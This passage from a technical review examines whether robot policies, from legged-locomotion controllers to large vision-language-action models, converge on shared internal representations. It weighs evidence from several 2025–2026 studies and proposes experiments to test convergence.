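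The same caution applies to transfer, the ability to control a robot that was absent from training. A URMA policy trained on the other 15 robots controlled the A1 well without further training, which shows that what one policy has learned applies beyond its training robots. But convergence is a relation between two policies, and transfer doesn't imply it. Two policies could both control a new robot even if one groups its states mainly by stride phase and the other mainly by speed. Convergence doesn't imply transfer either, because two policies with nearly identical representations could both fail on the new robot.

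Transfer isn't a good measure of breadth either, since training on a few similar robots may be enough to produce it. Training on just two close relatives of the A1 gave fairly good results. Training on the eight other four-legged robots worked as well as training on those eight plus the humanoids, the biped and the six-legged robot. Transfer to two humanoids, the H1 and Talos, failed at first, though the policy adapted quickly with further training. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025) extended the training set to 50 robots and improved transfer to humanoids, but this transfer was still clearly worse than transfer to four-legged robots.

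*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, trained a separate expert policy for each training robot, and then trained URMA policies to imitate different numbers of these experts. Policies trained on more bodies were better at controlling unseen ones. The benefit levelled off at about 100 bodies for robots with four or six legs but continued for humanoids. When training used only 5% of the bodies, adding more data soon stopped helping. *OmniAct* (2026) also found that training on more bodies improved control of unseen simulated robots.

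The embodiment-scaling paper also plots the vectors produced by the core network of the policy trained on the most bodies. The plot uses t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together in two dimensions. The vectors formed separate clusters for humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots, with further divisions by the number of knees. Patterns that crossed these categories were less clear. The plot gives little support for a representation common to all legged bodies, but it can't rule one out, because t-SNE can distort the distances between clusters.

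Some of the clustering may not be learned. URMA receives a description of every joint and sums their contributions, so even an untrained network might separate robots with different numbers of knees. McInroe and colleagues found a similar effect in a robot-arm policy that received compact codes instead of images.

The same experiment could easily be extended to test convergence. It includes policies of one design trained on 5% to 100% of the available bodies, and a comparison that increases only the amount of data. With several seeds at each level, researchers could give all the policies the same states and measure whether their alignment rises with the number of bodies.

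Training on more bodies does not always make the demands on a controller more varied. In *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025) generated 160 configurations from four robots by varying properties such as mass and leg dimensions, but all had four legs and 12 joints. They used the same reward throughout and note that it led to similar gaits. For the platonic hypothesis, 160 such bodies may provide less relevant variety than three very different motions on one body.

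Training on many bodies probably adds more to the task when the policy isn't told which body it has. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a separate network estimates a robot's joint limits and trunk mass from 0.4 seconds of recent movement. With these estimates, a real Go2 kept walking with a locked leg or a 5 kg load, while policies without them failed. Any controller needs some of this information to succeed on such bodies, as Nayebi's theorems on memory would suggest. But the team trained the estimator on the correct values, so agreement between two such estimators would show only that they had learned the same labels.

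### Thousands of motions on one body

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept the body fixed and varied the motions. Its controller runs on the G1 and learns by trial and error to copy recorded human movements. The training set contains 611 hours of movement in 8,447 subcategories, from ordinary walking to martial arts. Matching a reference motion is formally one task, but it is broad in the same sense as next-word prediction, which Huh and colleagues count as many tasks.

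The team trained versions with 1.2 million, 16 million and 42 million parameters. On motions from subcategories absent from training, success rose from 98.0% for the smallest to 99.6% for the largest, and the average position error fell from 27.7 to 23.8 millimetres. Because performance still improved with size, the capacity hypothesis is more plausible here than for the walking policy.

These versions can't test convergence as they stand, because the study reports variation across six checkpoints per configuration but doesn't compare seeds. The team also varied the amount of data, but drew the smaller sets evenly from all the subcategories. This sampling preserved most of the variety, so the experiment tested data volume more than breadth.

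SONIC does contain a shared representation, but its designers put it there. Three encoders read different kinds of command: a robot motion, a human motion, or a mixture of the two. Each turns its command into a vector z, and training includes the penalty

‖z_robot − z_human‖² + ‖z_robot − z_mixed‖² + ‖z_mixed − z_human‖²,

which is zero only if all three encoders give the same vector for the same motion. Without this penalty and a related one, the encoders' outputs diverged eight times as much. Training on thousands of motions, with one shared decoder, was evidently not enough to bring them equally close. That is a point against automatic convergence, though a limited one, since the encoders may have kept similar neighbourhoods even as the distances between their outputs grew.

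### An experiment with 180 controllers

Park's study has the right design but does not test controllers, and none of the controller studies above compares hidden activity between seeds as the number of tasks grows. A suitable experiment could use motion copying on a simulated G1. All the policies would have the same input format, unlike the walking, dancing and kicking policies of Cheng and colleagues. Following a reference motion would also limit differences in behaviour. Luo and colleagues have released 142,220 of their recordings, labelled and in a format that fits the G1.

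Every policy would learn from 25 clips of similar length. In the narrow condition, all 25 would show the same motion, performed by different people. The middle condition would have five clips of each of five motions, and the broad condition would have one clip of each of 25 motions. Unlike Park's design, this one keeps the number of clips constant. It also ensures that near-copies of one motion don't count as breadth. The motions should differ in which joints they use and in how the body touches the ground.

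The experiment would use three layer widths (128, 512 and 2,048 units), two separate collections of motions, and ten seeds for every combination. One collection would always include walking, and the other would always include a particular dance. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 180 policies, fewer than a tenth as many training runs as in the G1 weight study. Every policy would get the same amount of simulated experience, and a condition would count only if its policies could follow all their clips.

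The main comparison would be between policies trained with different seeds in the same condition, using walking states for the first collection and dancing states for the second. Every policy would have practised the motion it is tested on. The broad policies would have practised it least, which would probably lower their alignment, so a rise in alignment with breadth would be more convincing. Because the 45 pairs of policies in each condition come from only ten training runs, the margin of error should come from resampling the runs, not the pairs.

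Policies from different collections would allow a second, riskier comparison, in which low alignment could reflect unfamiliar motions alone.

The positions make different predictions about the main comparison, after correction for untrained networks and layer width.

| Position | More motions, same width | More width, same motions |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional universality | High alignment even with one motion, and little change | High alignment at every width |
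| Huh and colleagues | Alignment rises | Alignment rises, especially where wider networks copy the motions better |
| Contravariance | Alignment rises if the added motions require more units | No rise required, and a weaker guarantee once performance stops improving |
| Training method as the main cause | Little change, but a different optimiser or step size changes alignment | Little change |

To test contravariance, the team should also count how many units in one policy have a matching unit in another. If the narrow policies already scored close to the maximum, the team would need harder test states, such as recoveries from pushes, to reveal any remaining differences.

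## Large vision-language-action policies

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the largest and most broadly trained robot policies, so they should show convergence most clearly if Huh and colleagues are right. The openly available OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, some 200,000 times as many as the G1 walking policy. But researchers have rarely compared the representations of separately trained VLAs with each other. They have mostly studied how one model represents people and robots, or how well its representations match recorded movements.

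### From images and an instruction to motion

A VLA begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to answer questions about pictures. Its vision encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. The model also turns the words of the instruction into vectors. Transformer layers then combine the two sets, so that the vector for the word "egg" and the vectors for the patches showing an egg can influence each other.

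Engineers turn this network into a policy by training it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. It learns to predict the operator's next movements from the images and the instruction. OpenVLA produces movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces words. π0.5, the VLA that Kareer and colleagues studied, also has a smaller network called an action expert, which outputs a continuous trajectory. Each step of the trajectory has 16 numbers: six for the position and orientation of each of two hands, one for each gripper, and two for the movement of the base. For long tasks, the model first generates a short instruction for the next part of the task, such as picking up a spice bottle, and then acts on it.

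A VLA therefore produces many vectors for a single moment, one for each image patch and word. Researchers usually average them to get one representation per input. This averaging can hide differences in how two models represent individual objects in a scene.

### Human video helps after broad pretraining

For their study of π0.5, Kareer and colleagues recorded 14 hours of video of people who wore cameras on their heads and wrists while doing four household jobs. The team used software to estimate the hand movements and recorded them in nearly the same format as the robot's actions. The videos showed something missing from the robot recordings, such as an unfamiliar kitchen.

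The team started from six versions of the model. One had only vision-language training. Four had also trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task on the target robots, and the sixth added data from many other robots. The team trained two policies from each version, one only on robot recordings of the most similar task and the other on an equal mixture of those recordings and the human videos. The table gives the results for the most broadly pretrained version.

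| Job | Shown only in the human videos | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice rack and dresser figures are success rates, the table figure is a score for correctly placed objects, and the egg figure is sorting accuracy. Each comes from 20 to 40 trials, so the gain on the dresser is only about two standard errors.

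Human video gave no benefit to the versions with 0% or 25% of the robot pretraining, and large gains appeared only at 75% or more. On the dresser task, human video may have made the less pretrained versions worse. The egg task gives the clearest sign that pretraining changed what the model could learn from human video. As pretraining became more diverse, policies trained with human video kept improving, while those trained without it soon stopped because no robot recording showed sorting.

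All six versions have the same design, so the number of parameters can't explain the trend. The amount of robot data is harder to rule out, because training on more combinations of scene and task presumably also meant training on more recordings. Kareer and colleagues attribute the effect to the size and diversity of the data together.

### What overlapping clusters can show

In t-SNE plots of these finished policies, the human and robot clusters overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse. For each recorded moment, the team averaged the first 200 output vectors and plotted the average. All the policies had by then been trained on the same human and robot recordings, so the difference in overlap must come from pretraining.

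This comparison is within a single model, and a two-dimensional plot of this kind doesn't establish alignment even there. If the model represented each robot recording exactly like the matching human one but added the same fixed vector every time, the human and robot points would form separate clusters, even though the distances within each cluster matched perfectly. Conversely, the two clusters could overlap completely while a person opening a drawer landed next to a robot picking up an egg.

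Matched recordings can distinguish these cases. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-VLA*, used pairs of videos in which a person and a robot do the same task. For each human video, they checked whether the robot video with the most similar representation was its partner, and vice versa. An ordinary pretrained vision encoder found the right partner 44% of the time. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 93 pairs, for which chance would be about 1%. In a two-dimensional plot, however, the same encoder's representations of human and robot videos formed visibly separate clusters. An encoder can therefore separate human from robot videos and still match many pairs correctly, though some of those matches may come from shared objects and backgrounds.

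Zhu and colleagues then trained the encoder to bring partners together. They left its treatment of human videos unchanged and added a small adapter for robot videos. Part of the training penalty is

max(0, m + d(R_new, H) − d(R_old, H)),

where H is the representation of the human video, R_old and R_new are those of its robot partner before and after adaptation, and d is one minus their cosine similarity. The penalty disappears once the adapter has brought the robot video closer to its partner by at least the margin m. A further term keeps partners closer to each other than to other videos. The system also had to predict how a robot's scene would change from the movement a person made, and vice versa.

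The share of correct matches rose to 78.5%. When the team froze the encoder and trained policies on top of it, average success on 18 simulated tasks rose from 37.6% to 46.6%. An alternative training objective also raised the share of correct matches, to 53%, but lowered task success to 35%.

HARP shows that explicit training can add a good deal to the overlap a general-purpose encoder already has. This result doesn't contradict the finding that broad robot pretraining produces overlap by itself, because HARP started from an encoder without such pretraining.

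Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, replaced the visual impression of overlap with a number. They kept the robot data fixed and trained policies on between 1% and 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours of human video. For each policy they computed

R = ‖μ_human − μ_robot‖ / s,

where the two μ are the average representations of human and robot images and s is the typical spread within each group. A smaller R means less separation. Like a plot, R doesn't show whether matching moments lie together, but it is harder to misread.

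The team compared a VLA with a world action model (WAM), a robot policy that is built on a video generator and learns to predict both future video and actions. As the amount of human video grew, R fell in the VLA but showed no consistent fall at any of the layers examined in the WAM. Yet both policies benefited from the extra video. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in predicted wrist movement fell by 20% for the VLA and 19% for the WAM. Success on simulated household tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the WAM, although with 240 trials per score, chance could explain either rise.

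Policies can therefore learn from human video without bringing human and robot representations closer together, at least by this measure. That weakens the case that the overlap in π0.5 caused its gains. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a VLA need not represent the difference between a human hand and a robot hand because it only outputs actions in a shared format, whereas a WAM must represent what each hand looks like to predict the video. If so, overlap depends on the training objective as well as the breadth of the data.

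Two further comparisons partly separate size from breadth. Replacing the VLA's 4-billion-parameter backbone (the pretrained model it builds on) with an 8-billion-parameter one left the benefit of human video about the same. Breadth seemed to matter more, since policies trained on a single collection had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of those trained on several, with similar amounts of human video. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that robot supervision also differed between the two conditions. Both comparisons measure prediction error, so they don't show how size or breadth affects representations.

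### Comparing what a policy sees with how a robot moves

In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) extend the platonic hypothesis by treating a robot's movements as a third view of the world, alongside images and text. They ask whether more capable policies' representations of scenes reflect the movements those scenes call for.

Their main test used 6,000 recordings from DROID, a large dataset collected with one type of robot arm. From each recording, they gave the model one image and the written instruction and averaged the resulting vectors. They also took the recorded path of the robot's hand over the next few steps, including its orientation and the state of the gripper. They compared paths using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time so that a slow reach and a fast reach along the same path count as similar.

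The sensorimotor alignment score builds on the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. It compares each recording's nearest neighbours in the model's representations with its nearest neighbours in movement. The reported version, S², also accounts for how similar the shared neighbours are in the model's representations, and it corrects and rescales the result much as CKA does.

Xie and colleagues compared S² with success rates in several groups of models. The p-values in the table are one-tailed, so each is the probability of a correlation at least as high as the one observed if S² and success rate were unrelated.

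| Models | Number | Correlation with success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAs, in simulation | 12 | 0.717 | 95% interval 0.436 to 0.912 |
| Vision-language backbones, before robot training | 8 | 0.681 | p = 0.031 |
| World action models, in simulation | 6 | 0.718 | p = 0.054 |
| Real-robot policies, 110-step paths | 5 | 0.831 | p = 0.041 |
| Real-robot policies, 7-step paths | 5 | 0.429 | p = 0.236 |

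A backbone's success means the success of the VLAs that engineers later built from it. Scores on general visual question-answering tests did not predict that success (correlation −0.154), which suggests that S² measures something more relevant to action.

The real-robot result is much weaker than the headline figure of 0.831, which came from an exploratory analysis using paths of 110 steps. The planned analysis, using paths of 7 steps, gave 0.429. The result for the 12 VLAs is more stable, staying between 0.610 and 0.717 for all ten path lengths. But the 12 models are not independent, because five come from one project and three others share a backbone. Without the five, the correlation falls to 0.526 and, with seven models left, is not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

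As a control, Xie and colleagues scored three two-armed WAMs on recordings of a one-armed robot. The correlation between score and success fell from 0.999 to 0.246. This drop is encouraging, because a measure of fit between vision and movement should be less useful when the recordings come from a robot with a different body. But with only three models, a change in one model's score can produce a drop this large.

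Even a strong correlation would not show that policies converge, because S² compares each model with recorded movements and not with other models. Two models could match the movements equally well in different places. Suppose that each shares a fraction s of its neighbours with the movement data. The two models must then share at least

max(0, 2s − 1)

of their neighbours with each other. If both matched 80% of the movement neighbours, they would have to share at least 60% with each other. If both matched 50% or less, they might share none. S² is not exactly a fraction of shared neighbours, but for the 12 VLAs on 7-step paths it ranges only from 0.017 to 0.036, far too low to guarantee any agreement between models.

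The scores also give no clear evidence that larger models organise scenes more closely around movement. Among the backbones not trained for robotics, the Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.0217, 0.0232 and 0.0207, and the Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion scored 0.0188 and 0.0190. CogACT, a VLA whose action network comes in three sizes, scored between 0.032 and 0.033 at all three. These comparisons do not test the capacity hypothesis, which concerns agreement between networks.

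S² also seems to matter less when a policy can learn to compensate for a poor representation. Across 14 frozen vision encoders, its correlation with success was 0.677 when policies learned from very few demonstrations and 0.236 when they had the most. Policies that learned by trial and error from task rewards showed no positive correlation. Narrow locomotion policies usually learn this way, so the results for VLAs can't substitute for evidence about them.

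### What robot training takes away

A vision-language model learns from a far wider range of images than any robot collects. Training it on robot recordings therefore narrows its task. If more general tasks make representations converge, this narrowing could move the model's representations away from those of other broadly trained models.

Huh and colleagues reported that CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, was more aligned with language models than vision models trained without text were. Its alignment fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. This result fits the claim about breadth, but CLIP's original training had pushed it towards agreement with text, so the fall may show only what happens when that training stops.

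In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) looked for similar losses in OpenVLA. In their test, a robot arm must put a carrot on the board that shows a named colour, shape, road sign or other symbol. They gave the same scenes to the vision-language model behind OpenVLA and asked it which board showed the symbol and where it was.

The original model got 62% of the public-information signs right, and OpenVLA got 24%. Accuracy also fell from 62% to 32% for weather symbols and from 48% to 29% for road signs. For colours, both models scored 69%. Every version of the task requires the same simple movement, so poor motor control alone can't explain the losses, because it would have lowered accuracy on colours too. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that robot recordings contain plenty of useful colour cues but few weather symbols.

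The basic ability to tell objects apart survives much better. A simple classifier trained on OpenVLA's visual features to recognise 100 kinds of object in photographs reached 79.9% accuracy with the released model. Accuracy was 77.5% after OpenVLA was trained further on 1,400 demonstrations of a narrower set of tasks.

In another test, the team gave OpenVLA pictures of cups, bottles and knives and plotted its vectors for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife". The three words formed distinct clusters in the original vision-language model but overlapped in OpenVLA. This overlap is a sign that the model lost distinctions between the words, whereas Kareer and colleagues took overlap between human and robot recordings as a sign of a shared representation. The transfer results make lost distinctions alone an unlikely explanation for the overlap in π0.5, since a model that had stopped distinguishing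 between inputs should not have become better at sorting eggs. But a plot of human and robot recordings is not enough to rule out that explanation.

Protecting the original representation is not as simple as freezing it. When Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's vision encoder during the additional training, the policy failed almost completely, with success rates of 1% to 5% across 13 tests of unfamiliar conditions. They had more success by training the policy to minimise

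L_action + λL_match,

where L_action is the error in predicting actions and L_match is lower when the policy's visual vectors are more similar to those of a fixed, general-purpose vision model. The team set λ, the weight of this second term, to 0.2. Average success rose from 53% to 61% in tests with new objects and instructions, from 66% to 72% with altered images, and from 33% to 39% with changed starting positions and movements.

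Kachaev and colleagues based the method on the platonic hypothesis. The method's success supports the idea that general visual representations are useful to robots, but they trained for the agreement with the vision model. The success also shows that ordinary robot training preserves less of that agreement than would be useful.

Robot training can also add structure that the original model lacked. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, S² averaged 0.0204 for the vision-language models and 0.0280 for the VLAs. A representation can become better organised for movement while losing knowledge of road signs. Losing general knowledge also doesn't necessarily make policies diverge from each other. Two VLAs trained on the same narrow recordings might both move away from general-purpose models and towards a common specialised representation. Measuring each model's loss separately can't show whether that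 happens.

### General and memorised features

A robot policy can perform a task by using features that apply to many situations or by recalling particular demonstrations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that the same models do both. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions in a layer's activity, each a candidate feature, and describes the activity at each moment using only a few of them.

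The team sorted the features with a classifier whose inputs include how many recordings a feature responds to and how often it activates. Features that respond across many recordings count as general, and those tied to particular episodes count as memorised. To test whether features affect behaviour, the team added some of the general ones to the model's activations while the robot worked. Across several tasks and scenes, the robot's behaviour changed in ways that matched what each feature seemed to represent.

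Most features were memorised. The table gives Swann and colleagues' counts, added up over several layers of each model.

| Model and data | Active features | General features | Share general |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 simulated tasks) | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks) | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, one part of LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

The fourfold difference between the two π0.5 rows fits the idea that broader training produces more general features. But DROID is also much larger than LIBERO, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of breadth from that of the amount of data. A count of features also understates how much a model relies on the general ones, because a feature that responds in most recordings is used more often than one that responds in a single episode.

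The share of memorised features depends heavily on the method. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, also applied sparse autoencoders to π0.5 on LIBERO, but examined different layers and sorted the features into three groups. They classed 64% of visual-stream features as memorised, compared with the 97% that Swann and colleagues found. About 35% responded to the current situation in a general way, and 1% seemed to predict what would happen next. In X-VLA, another VLA, 99% of visual features were memorised, compared with 10% in LingBot-VA, a WAM that predicts future images before acting. Mai and colleagues describe their labels as weak and probabilistic, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact percentages.

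These studies show that large policies learn features that apply across tasks, which universality requires, but not that separately trained policies learn the same ones. A direct test would look in OpenVLA for counterparts of π0.5's general and memorised features. If the general features had close counterparts much more often, that would support the view that solving many tasks makes networks converge. Memorised features might also match if both models had trained on the same recordings, so the test would need models with separate robot data.

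### Inherited backbones

If two VLAs have matching features, they might have inherited them from a shared backbone rather than learned them during control training. Even different vision-language models may share a vision encoder or much of their training data.

The versions of π0.5 that Kareer and colleagues compared all began with the same vision-language weights, as did the VLAs that Yuan and colleagues trained on different amounts of human video. Inheriting those weights therefore can't explain why human and robot representations came closer in some of these models than in others. Neither study included a model that began robot training from random weights, so the inherited weights may still have been necessary for the effect.

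Three vision encoders that had never been trained to control a robot had an average sensorimotor score of 0.0246, compared with 0.0278 for the encoders inside the 12 VLAs. This suggests that most of the fit between images and movements in a VLA exists before any robot training. But the two groups contain different encoders, so robot training may not account for the whole difference in scores.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.0188 before robot training and 0.0245 after training that could change all its layers. When its vision encoder stayed frozen, the score fell to 0.0144, and success was 40% lower than with full training. Robot training can therefore change an inherited representation substantially, in either direction. The rest of the training recipe also matters. Two VLAs with Qwen2.5 backbones and different action networks, trained on the same named data sets, scored 0.0353 and 0.0242. Policies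 with a shared origin can evidently differ in how closely their representations follow movement.

None of this shows whether robot training brings policies closer to each other, but the models needed to find out already exist. VLM4VLA, a project whose results Xie and colleagues used, turned eight vision-language models into VLAs with the same kind of action network, robot data and training settings. Researchers could give all the models the same robot images and instructions, then measure alignment before and after robot training in the 23 of 28 possible pairs that combine models from different series. A rise in alignment would mean that training had brought the models closer, while no change would mean that any agreement between the finished VLAs was probably inherited from the original vision-language models.

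A rise could still come from seeing the same images rather than from learning to act. To test this, the team could train more copies on the same images and instructions but shuffle the actions between recordings. Only a larger rise with the correct actions would be evidence that control itself makes the models converge. The team could then repeat the training with few robot tasks and with many, keeping the number of recordings constant, to see whether that effect depends on task breadth.
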